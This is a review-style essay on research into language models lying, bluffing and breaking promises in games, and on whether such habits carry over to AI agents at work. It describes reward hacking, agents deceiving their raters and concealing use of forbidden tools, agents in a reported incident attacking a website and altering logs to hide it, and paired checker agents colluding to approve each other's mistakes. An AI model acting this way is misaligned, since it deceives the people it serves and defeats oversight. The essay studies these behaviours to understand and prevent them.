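Cicero's language model learned only to predict human messages, so winning or losing a game never changed what it wrote. Other researchers have trained language models on the results of games played through language. If such a model lies more after training than before, the training is a likely cause. Many more studies only prompt a general-purpose model, giving it the rules and a goal without training it on the game, so practice at winning that game can't explain any lies it tells.

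### Bargainers that learned to feign interest

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment with trained models in which two agents divided five to seven books, hats and balls by exchanging messages in English. Each agent had private values for the items that totalled 10 for the whole collection. An agent scored the value of the items it received, but both scored zero if they reached no deal or recorded different deals.

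The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 dialogues between people. One copy then trained to increase its own score against a frozen copy of the imitator. When both copies learned, their messages drifted away from human language. The reward counted only points, and agents can score as well with a private code as with English, as the Hanabi agents did. To keep the messages readable, the researchers kept the partner frozen and added one update for imitating people after every four updates for points.

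An agent that wants the book and has no use for the hats can first claim to want the hats, then give them up in exchange for the book. The claim is a lie because it conflicts with the agent's own values. Lewis and colleagues found instances of this tactic, which nobody had programmed. The agents probably didn't learn it by imitation, since the researchers describe the people in their data as generally honest. But a few instances don't show how often the agents lie, and a higher rate of lying after training than before would be better evidence that training caused it.

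The table gives the agent's average score followed by its partner's. The agent with planning drafted 10 possible messages at each turn, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the one with the best average result.

| Agent | Against the imitator | Against people | Negotiations with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
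| Trained for points | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Trained for points, with planning | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Training helped the agent a lot against the imitator it had practiced with, but not against people. With planning, the agent outscored its human partners, but more than four in ten negotiations failed.

### Training for profit

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) compared a bargaining model's honesty before and after training. In each round, a buyer and a seller each send a message and a price. They trade once the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, at the average of the two. If the seller would accept $1 for a bag of rice and the buyer would pay $2, each gains 50 cents at a price of $1.50. Either side can profit from misstating its limit, because the other may then accept a worse price.

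The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, with its own profit as the reward. It got better deals and became less honest, although honesty was not part of the reward. This happened in several versions of the training. When a buyer and a seller trained together, they ended up bargaining aggressively, which favoured the seller and reduced the total gain from trade. That total depends only on whether the two sides trade, so more of their negotiations must have ended without a deal.

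Models that were prompted rather than trained for profit were also dishonest. The researchers tested five, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and used GPT-5.2 to score their honesty on a scale where 0 is an outright lie, 1 is misleading but technically true, and 4 is helping the other side at one's own expense. When only one side knew the other's limit, that side averaged between 1.01 and 1.26.

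These models gained little from their private knowledge. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both sides, a seller who knew the buyer's limit got 29 per cent of the available gain, while the uninformed buyer got 70 per cent. Uninformed agents opened with offers beyond the other side's limit about two-thirds of the time. Informed agents made less demanding first offers and conceded more.

### Rewards for listening and speaking

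In social deduction games, a hidden minority tries to mislead the majority. In Among Us, crewmates complete tasks while one or more impostors kill them. When someone finds a body, the survivors talk and then vote on whom to eject.

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats listening and speaking as separate skills. A crewmate learns to listen by predicting the impostor's identity from what it has seen and heard. It learns to speak by earning a reward when its message moves the other crewmates' predictions towards the real impostor. For example, if Red is the impostor and a message raises another crewmate's estimate of that from 0.3 to 0.5, the speaker earns a reward. This feedback arrives much more often than a win or a loss, so the model can learn which messages helped.

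Training the crewmates to win the game greatly improved their results. Adding the listening task improved them further, and adding the speaking reward improved them again. But the trained crewmates sometimes lied, even though their side benefits from accurate information. The speaking reward could encourage this, because an invented sighting of the real impostor earns the same reward as a true one if the listeners believe it. Human crewmates often lie too, so the model may have learned to lie from the text it was trained on earlier.

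*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) suggests judging language model agents by whether they understand the situation, whether their messages have the intended effect, and whether that effect serves a proper collective goal. An agent could meet all three standards with a false message, so honesty needs a separate test. In the paper's experiments, the opposing sides did not learn at the same time, and the paper warns that training them simultaneously could lead to escalation or cycles.

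Training to win doesn't always make a model lie more. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026), training on hidden-role games raised a model's win rate on the hidden side from 51.9 to 74.4 per cent against Gemma-3-27B. The rate stayed at 37.5 per cent against Qwen3.8-27B, which suggests that the model learned to deceive its training opponent in particular. Yet on a separate test of lying, the share of dialogues containing outright falsehoods fell from 62 to 47 per cent. This may be because the model also played for the majority, where accurate evidence helps it win. When it played that role in the training games, it cited specific evidence in 17 per cent of its speeches, up from 11 per cent.

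Longer training raised the win rate in the training games from 81.1 to 85.6 per cent but lowered it in unfamiliar games from 54.4 to 44.7 per cent. The model's speeches also became formulaic, another sign that rewarding a model for winning does little to preserve ordinary language.

*SPIRAL* (2025) uses self-play on zero-sum games to improve language models' reasoning. In a two-player zero-sum game, neither side benefits from a reputation for keeping promises, so this training can't show whether self-play would teach language models to cooperate.

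### Broken promises in Diplomacy

General-purpose models that were not trained to play Diplomacy also break promises in it. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) gave models a written description of the board and had them play the full-press game. It measured the reliability of four models, each playing France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o picked out France's promises, and another checked them against France's next orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises, 35.2 per cent, and Kimi K2 the largest, 51.2 per cent. The table shows how often the models broke each kind of promise.

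| Model | Not to attack, or to protect | To stay out of a conflict | To attack together | To support another player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues think the models broke the promises that would most limit their freedom, but incompetence could produce much the same pattern. A player can stay out of a conflict by doing nothing, while supporting an ally requires an order that exactly matches the ally's move. The researchers report that models rarely gave support orders and often got them wrong, and the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise.

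At least one betrayal looks deliberate. Kimi K2, playing France, threatened Italy with war unless it withdrew two armies. Italy fully complied, but France later invaded. Kimi K2 wrote in its private diary that its army in Tuscany was in position to threaten Italy. But when Kimi K2 played Turkey against the stronger model o3, it gave up Constantinople in return for a ceasefire.

The prompts may have encouraged betrayal. They set "world domination" as the goal and told the models to expand aggressively. After each round of talks, they asked which agreed moves the model intended to carry out, which presents breaking an agreement as a normal option. Prompt wording strongly affected play. With more aggressive prompts, the share of Mistral Small's orders that left a unit in place fell from 58.9 to 24.1 per cent.

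### Comparing models with people

O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, designed a simpler game based on Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each secretly aims to capture two particular regions. They negotiate in private, and nothing enforces their agreements. Forty people played 82 games in total, with one person facing three language models from a pool of six in each game. The researchers then had models play from the same starting positions without people.

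| Player | Agreements kept | Negotiations with deception | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65.4% | Not measured | 41.5% |
| Pool of six models | 70.2% | 20.2% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.7% | 31.2% | 44.6% |

According to the paper's abstract, people were significantly less reliable than models, but the difference between people and the pool of models could easily be chance (p = 0.43). Only the difference between people and Gemini 3.1 Pro is clear. Gemini kept more of its agreements than the pool did but deceived its partners more often. This is possible because a player can hide its objective from an ally and still do what it promised. The researchers identified deception from the models' written reasoning and had nothing equivalent for the human players.

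In a larger set of games, the researchers prompted models from the pool to deceive when necessary. The share of negotiations involving deception rose from 21.1 to 83.0 per cent, the share of agreements kept fell from 70.6 to 62.2 per cent, and the models' win rate rose from 22.2 to 32.7 per cent. But a prompt to bargain more aggressively raised the win rate almost as much, to 30.9 per cent. All the opponents were language models, and people might have been harder to fool.

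### Lies planned in advance

Shi and colleagues tested both the mixed groups described earlier and groups of five copies of the same model. In each of ten rounds, every model wrote a private plan, announced an action and then chose one. Comparing the plan, the announcement and the choice shows whether a broken promise was a lie from the start or a later change of plan.

| Model | Game with a low rate of broken promises | Game with a high rate |
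|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Weakest link, 0% | Volunteer's dilemma, 61.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Weakest link, 15.3% | Diner's dilemma, 96.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Tragedy of the commons, 10.2% | El Farol bar, 98.6% |

In weakest link, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so honest announcements help all players. In the diner's dilemma, a player can gain by persuading the others to order cheap meals and then ordering an expensive one. The differences between these games fit the theory of cheap talk, which predicts more honesty when players' interests are more closely aligned.

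In the settings where the models broke promises most often, they had planned more than 90 per cent of the breaches before making the promise. But in the volunteer's dilemma, where the whole group loses unless someone makes a sacrifice, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5 per cent of its broken promises, so most were changes of mind.

Experience within a game could reduce dishonesty without any further training. In the first round of the diner's dilemma, all the Claude agents broke their promises. After they saw the result, the rate of broken promises fell to 6 per cent in the second round and was between 12 and 28 per cent in later rounds.

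Some false announcements are hard to explain as attempts to win. In the diner's dilemma, groups of Llama agents usually announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. An agent trying to exploit the others would do the reverse. Shi and colleagues told the models to maximise their outcome and asked them separately what they would do and what they would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

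Stakes and deadlines can also change a model's conduct. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 simulated nuclear crises in which models announced their intentions before acting. Without a deadline, Claude almost always did what it announced while the stakes were low, but escalated further than it announced as the conflict grew. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained and did what it announced, but under a deadline it launched sudden nuclear attacks. The Learned Deviator in Kramár and colleagues' experiment also kept its word until a decisive moment, but its designers had tuned it to win, whereas Payne only prompted Claude and GPT-5.2.

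### Games that require lying

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) reports on 1,100 games of Among Us in which Llama 3.2 played every role. Another language model classified 91.2 per cent of the deceptive statements as vague or noncommittal and 2.2 per cent as outright false. Neither kind predicted which side won.

Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages plain lies but still allows evasion, though they did not compare Llama with a version without that training. Vague statements were also the most common kind among crewmates, who had no killings to hide, so some of the vagueness may have been ordinary imprecision.

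Newer models can carry out elaborate deceptions. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had models play 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, in which the evil players know who their teammates are and the good players do not. Copies of one model played the good team and copies of another played the evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was about 430 Elo points stronger than Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so it would be expected to win about 92 per cent of games between them.

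In one game, the leader of Astra's evil team claimed to be the Investigator, a good character who learns who might be evil. A teammate privately suggested that the leader accuse him, because his own power would still help their side after his death. The good players executed the teammate, confirmed that he had been evil, and came to trust the leader, who survived until the evil team won.

Such games measure how well a model lies when its role requires lying, but not how often it would lie if honesty served its goal equally well.

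### Did training to win make them lie?

Miceli-Barone and colleagues' comparison supports the idea that training to win can make a model lie, at least for one small model in one kind of game. It can't explain why prompted models lie. Those models may have learned similar habits from reinforcement learning on other tasks, but none of the experiments above tests this.

Instructions affect how much models deceive. O'Neill and colleagues' prompt made deception about four times as common. In bidding games, *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that explicit permission to deceive raised a measure of deception from 0.36 to 0.62. But high-performing models without step-by-step reasoning won less often with permission (66 per cent) than without it (80 per cent). Both studies found some deception even without such a prompt. An instruction to win may be enough to produce deception if the model predicts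 that lying will help.

A model may also be playing the part of a liar. O'Neill and colleagues note that a harmless-looking game led models to deceive and betray in ways they would refuse if asked directly. If a model treats the game as fiction, its lies may reveal more about how it plays a character than about how it would treat a real customer.

Another possible cause is imitation of human players. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compared three prompted models with people on eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. The models fell short of people in offering reassurance and sharing personal thoughts. Fine-tuning on 18,420 human dialogue turns brought their style closer to people's. The study did not measure lying, but a model that copies how people negotiate could also copy their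 lies. The turns came only from players who were gaining supply centres, so imitating them partly trains a model to win, even without a reward for winning.

Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues introduced Welfare Diplomacy in 2023, a variant of the game that rewards peace instead of conquest. Each year, players earn a point for each supply centre they hold in excess of their units, so a player with six centres and four units earns two points. Prompted language models achieved high total welfare in this version, but a more aggressive player could exploit them. This suggests that models given a different goal can cooperate without new training, although high welfare does not show that they were honest.

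Researchers could separate these causes by having several copies of one model play the same bargaining game against the same partners and changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training to win | Train copies on their own profit, on joint profit, or on a reward unrelated to the deal | Lying rises mainly in the copies trained on their own profit |
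| Instructions | Ask for a fair deal instead of the highest profit | Lying falls without new training |
| Role-play | Describe the same payoffs as real work instead of a game | Lying falls |
| Imitation | Fine-tune copies on human negotiations with and without the lies | The copies that saw lies lie more |
| General training | Compare versions from before and after safety training | The later version lies less, or replaces lies with vague answers |

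The causes may also combine. For example, training for profit might increase lying only when the prompt asks for the highest profit, so the researchers would need to test each trained copy with each prompt. They should also avoid relying only on the model's written plans, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge may not reflect what drives its choices. A bargaining game makes this easier because researchers can check any claim about a side's limit against its recorded true limit.

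## Whether conduct learned in games carries over to AI systems at work

Language models lie and break promises in games, but people mostly use them for other work. Whether their play should worry anyone outside the game depends on three claims:

1. Training a system to succeed makes it more deceptive where deception pays.
2. Systems at work will meet situations where deception pays.
3. Conduct learned in one setting appears in others.

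Together, these claims imply that training a model to win a game like Diplomacy could make it less honest with customers or colleagues. Even if nothing carried over from games, a sales model trained directly on sales results might learn to deceive customers on the job.

### When deception earns more than honesty

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the message that most readers preferred. In a second version, they also trained the model to predict the readers' comments. The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful.

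GPT-4o compared the finished messages with the original product descriptions, biographies and articles. The table gives the share of messages it flagged as false or misleading.

| Task and model | Before training | Trained on preferred messages | Trained on comments as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
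| Elections, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Most of the rates rose, but some of the changes are tiny. Qwen's rate in sales rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent, which is about five more pitches out of 1,024. The simulated customers preferred the new version of Qwen to the original only 50.08 per cent of the time, so its appeal to them can hardly explain the increase. Llama's posts became more popular while its false claims became rarer. With a second simulated audience, false claims in sales rose again, but those in elections did not rise on average.

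Some of the flagged messages may also be mistakes. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the article said at least 78. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would help show how much of the increase comes from pleasing the audience and how much from the extra training itself.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, offer a more exact account of when training should produce bluffing. Suppose a model inspects a program that contains a bug. It can declare the program correct, which earns *b* because the checker cannot verify the verdict. Or it can look for an input that reveals the bug, which earns *r* if the checker accepts it. If the search succeeds with probability *p*, honest effort earns *pr* on average, so it pays better when

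pr / b > 1.

If *r* is 1, *p* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.4, the ratio is 0.75 and bluffing is more rewarding at first. But practice can raise *p*. Bottman and Oblomkov describe honesty as a race because *p* has to rise far enough before the model gives up looking for bugs. If it reaches 0.5 in time, the ratio becomes 1.25 and honesty is more rewarding.

In experiments on small logic programs and school mathematics problems, honesty never collapsed in runs that started with a ratio above 1. Some runs that started slightly below 1 also stayed honest, but not when the researchers gave the same average reward at random, which left the model no reason to get better at finding bugs. After honesty collapsed in one set of runs, a simple classifier could still recover the correct answer from the model's internal activity, so the model's false verdicts were not just a result of ignorance.

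However, a reward for winning may be too crude to teach deception. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, a model trained only on wins and losses reached a win rate of about 88 per cent in Werewolf but ended at about 38 per cent. A win depends on everyone's statements and votes, so it gives little information about which statement helped. Models learned to steer votes when the reward directly measured their effect on the votes. This suggests that rewarding influence is more likely to teach a model to mislead people than rewarding only the final result.

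### Whether work offers the same rewards

People who judge an agent's work often see only part of what it did. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) tested how this affects agents in role-playing, online shopping and answering questions with a search tool. Models deceived their raters in the first two tasks even without further training. Training for task success raised the rate of deception to nearly 100 per cent in all three. In the search task, for example, agents used forbidden tools without disclosing it.

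Real people preferred the pitches of El and Zou's trained Llama model to those of the original model in 520 of 925 comparisons. This suggests that a company could increase sales with such training and have little reason to look for its side effects, though it does not show that the false claims were what persuaded people. If customers start using AI agents to buy things, sellers may train their models to persuade those agents instead.

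The payoffs at work can change, though. A real customer can check a claim, return a product or stop buying from the company, while El and Zou's simulated customers saw only the pitches. US law forbids deceptive commercial practices. Developers can also block some kinds of training. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's election data, although El and Zou found no similar restriction for sales or social media.

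In the study that found nearly universal deception, a new evaluation method brought the rate close to zero, and the agents still performed well on the tasks. Path-specific objectives are another way to remove the incentive to deceive. But any method that relies on detecting deception still leaves an incentive to deceive in ways it misses.

### From hidden-role games to an assistant's answers

Few experiments train a language model on a deceptive game and then test its honesty elsewhere. The most direct one is in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*. After training Qwen3-4B on three hidden-role games, the researchers gave it 290 dialogues from the AI-LieDar test, in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a known product fault. Another language model played the human and judged the answers.

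| Stage of training | Truthful | Evasive or partly false | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before game training | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitating winning turns by stronger models | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 rounds of training to win | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 rounds | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Imitation training made the model more truthful. When asked about one product, the original model said there were no known issues, while the imitation-trained model mentioned a problem with the zipper. Further training to win made outright falsehoods rarer still, but the model gave evasive answers instead. It misled the other person in 74 per cent of dialogues after imitation and 76 per cent after the full training, and the share of truthful answers did not change significantly.

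The model's lies in the games changed in a similar way. When it played for the hidden side, it accused someone it knew to be innocent in 22 per cent of its speeches after imitation and in 40 per cent at the end of training. False statements about the game fell from 13 to 7 per cent, excluding one game where the hidden side's task affects the count. Other players could check such statements against the record, but they couldn't disprove an accusation as easily.

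These results suggest that a style of deception can carry over from games to an assistant's work, but they don't show that the games made the model more deceptive overall. The evidence comes from one small model, and the researchers did not compare it with a copy trained on something other than games. The trained model took no action on about 4 per cent of its turns, up from 0.1 per cent after imitation, and the judge may have counted some of those turns as evasion. Training one copy to play only the hidden side and another to play only the majority would show whether practice at deceiving is the cause.

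### How misconduct spreads

Experiments have found that training models on examples of misconduct can change their behaviour more broadly. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that models trained on bad answers became dishonest in other situations, for example by lying under pressure. This happened even when only 1 per cent of the training examples were bad and the rest were ordinary. A model also became less honest after learning from interactions that included a small proportion of biased users.

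In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task properly. They checked separately whether an answer passed the tests and whether its mathematics was correct, so an answer that passed with incorrect mathematics was a hack. When 1 per cent of the examples that a model imitated contained hacks, it learned to hack too. Reinforcement learning then made hacking more common and spread it to other kinds of problem.

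Earlier safety training may not prevent this. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that such training can make harmful behaviour either more or less likely during later reinforcement learning, depending on the design of the environment.

It is unclear how much of this applies to games. A model that hacks a test by passing it without solving the problem defeats the purpose of the task, and might learn from this to ignore what people want. Bluffing at poker is different because the other players expect it. If models learn this difference, bluffing should carry over to other work less than hacking does. An experiment could test this by training two copies of a model on the same bluffs, describing them as legal moves to one copy and as rule violations to the other.

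### How good conduct spreads, or fails to

Anthropic had a related problem when it tried to teach good behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then compared several kinds of additional training.

| Additional training | Amount of text, in millions of tokens | Rate of misconduct |
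|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its values | About 30 | About 3% |
| More examples with a discussion of values | 85 | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like those in the test. It also carried over better, giving the best overall result on a broader check for misconduct. Training on situations like the test improved results on the test but not on the broader check. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

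The result depended on the quality of the explanations. Claude drafted the advice and then revised it to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model. When the researchers skipped the revision, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent, barely lower than with no additional training.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values if they had first been trained on different documents about their intended character. Similarly, a model that has learned why bluffing is acceptable in poker may be more likely to confine it to poker than one that has only learned that bluffing works.

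This also limits what designers can expect from rewarding honest play. An agent that keeps its promises in Diplomacy because other players punish a breach has not necessarily learned to keep them when nobody can punish it. Bottman and Oblomkov did find that a model could stay honest after a generous reward for honest work was cut. It remained at least 67 per cent honest in all three runs, while the same model trained with the low reward from the start fell to between 4 and 15 per cent. But the task stayed the same, and the generous stage may have made the model better at finding bugs, in which case honest work would still have earned it more reward.

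### The case against drawing lessons from games

A program that can only act within a game cannot carry habits from it into other settings. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) rates Solly, the self-play agent for liar's poker, as a minimal risk for this reason. Solly can only bid, challenge or rebid, and each game starts afresh, so its bluffs can't affect anything else. Libratus and DeepNash are limited in the same way.

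Language models are different because the same network can play Diplomacy and advise a customer. But a model may bluff when asked to play a game and be honest otherwise. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested language models on 1,535 high-stakes situations involving several parties, and found that describing a situation in formal game-theory terms made the models more selfish. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude was more likely to misbehave when a scenario gave it a different name, which suggests that it was partly playing a character. Studies of games may therefore exaggerate how selfish or dishonest models would be at work.

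The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* adds that models' training data probably includes discussion of the classic games, and that irrelevant changes in wording can alter how the models play. It also cites a 2024 study to argue that such agents are not very strategic. That last objection has weakened as models have improved. GPT-6 Astra, for example, carried out elaborate deceptions in Blood on the Clocktower.

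But these objections also make it harder to infer good behaviour from games. If wording has such a large effect, a model that keeps its promises under one description of a negotiation may break them under another. In *GT-HarmBench*, the best available models reached the best outcome for the group in only 61 per cent of cases. Changing the rules or incentives improved the results by up to 31 per cent.

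Agents can also do real harm during a test. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills when they broke into the website of another company, Hugging Face. Santos Paulo (2026) reports in *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* that 1,206 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. They also tried to alter their activity logs to hide what they had done. The incident doesn't show that training on games caused this behaviour.

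### Agents that trust each other can still harm people

The agents in the Hugging Face incident cooperated well, but against the wishes of the people running the test. In a September 2026 essay, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio traces such behaviour to two parts of a model's training. Models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing their own goals. Reinforcement learning then rewards actions that achieve goals, and several agents with overlapping goals can achieve more by communicating. Bengio offers these explanations as hypotheses, but if they are right, agents could learn to cooperate against people without any training on games.

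Cooperation between agents is not enough to protect the people they work for, because it improves the players' payoffs, and those people may not be players. For example, if two agents check each other's work for a company, their cooperation may benefit them but not the company.

| What the agents do | Agents' rewards | Company's result |
|---|---|---|
| Both check honestly | 2, 2 | 4 |
| Both approve everything | 3, 3 | −5 |
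| The first checks honestly, the second approves everything | 4, 0 | 2 |

For the agents, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperating" means overlooking each other's mistakes. Suppose they follow grim trigger, approving everything until one of them reports a mistake and then checking honestly forever. With γ again as the weight on the next round, continuing to approve everything is at least as good as reporting when

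3 / (1 − γ) ≥ 4 + 2γ / (1 − γ), which gives γ ≥ 1/2.

Reciprocity then sustains trust between the agents at the company's expense. Training both agents on the sum of their rewards would make this worse, because they get 6 in total for approving everything and 4 for any other choice. Algorithms that learn to keep prices high together harm customers in the same way.

The company can make this kind of trust harder to sustain. If it raises the reward for reporting a mistake from 4 to 6, the agents need a γ of at least 3/4 to keep approving everything. It could also pair agents that are unlikely to meet again. But the same measures could make it harder for agents to cooperate on honest work, which also depends on trust.

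Groups of agents can also cause harm without colluding. Agents from different developers may misunderstand each other's signals, as the Hanabi players did, or compete for a resource that both of their users need. In the essay *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) argue that making models well behaved one at a time is not enough once agents work together. The example of the two checkers supports this, because each agent might report every mistake when tested alone, with no partner to protect. To detect the problem, the company would have to test the agents together over many rounds and measure its own losses as well as the agents' rewards.
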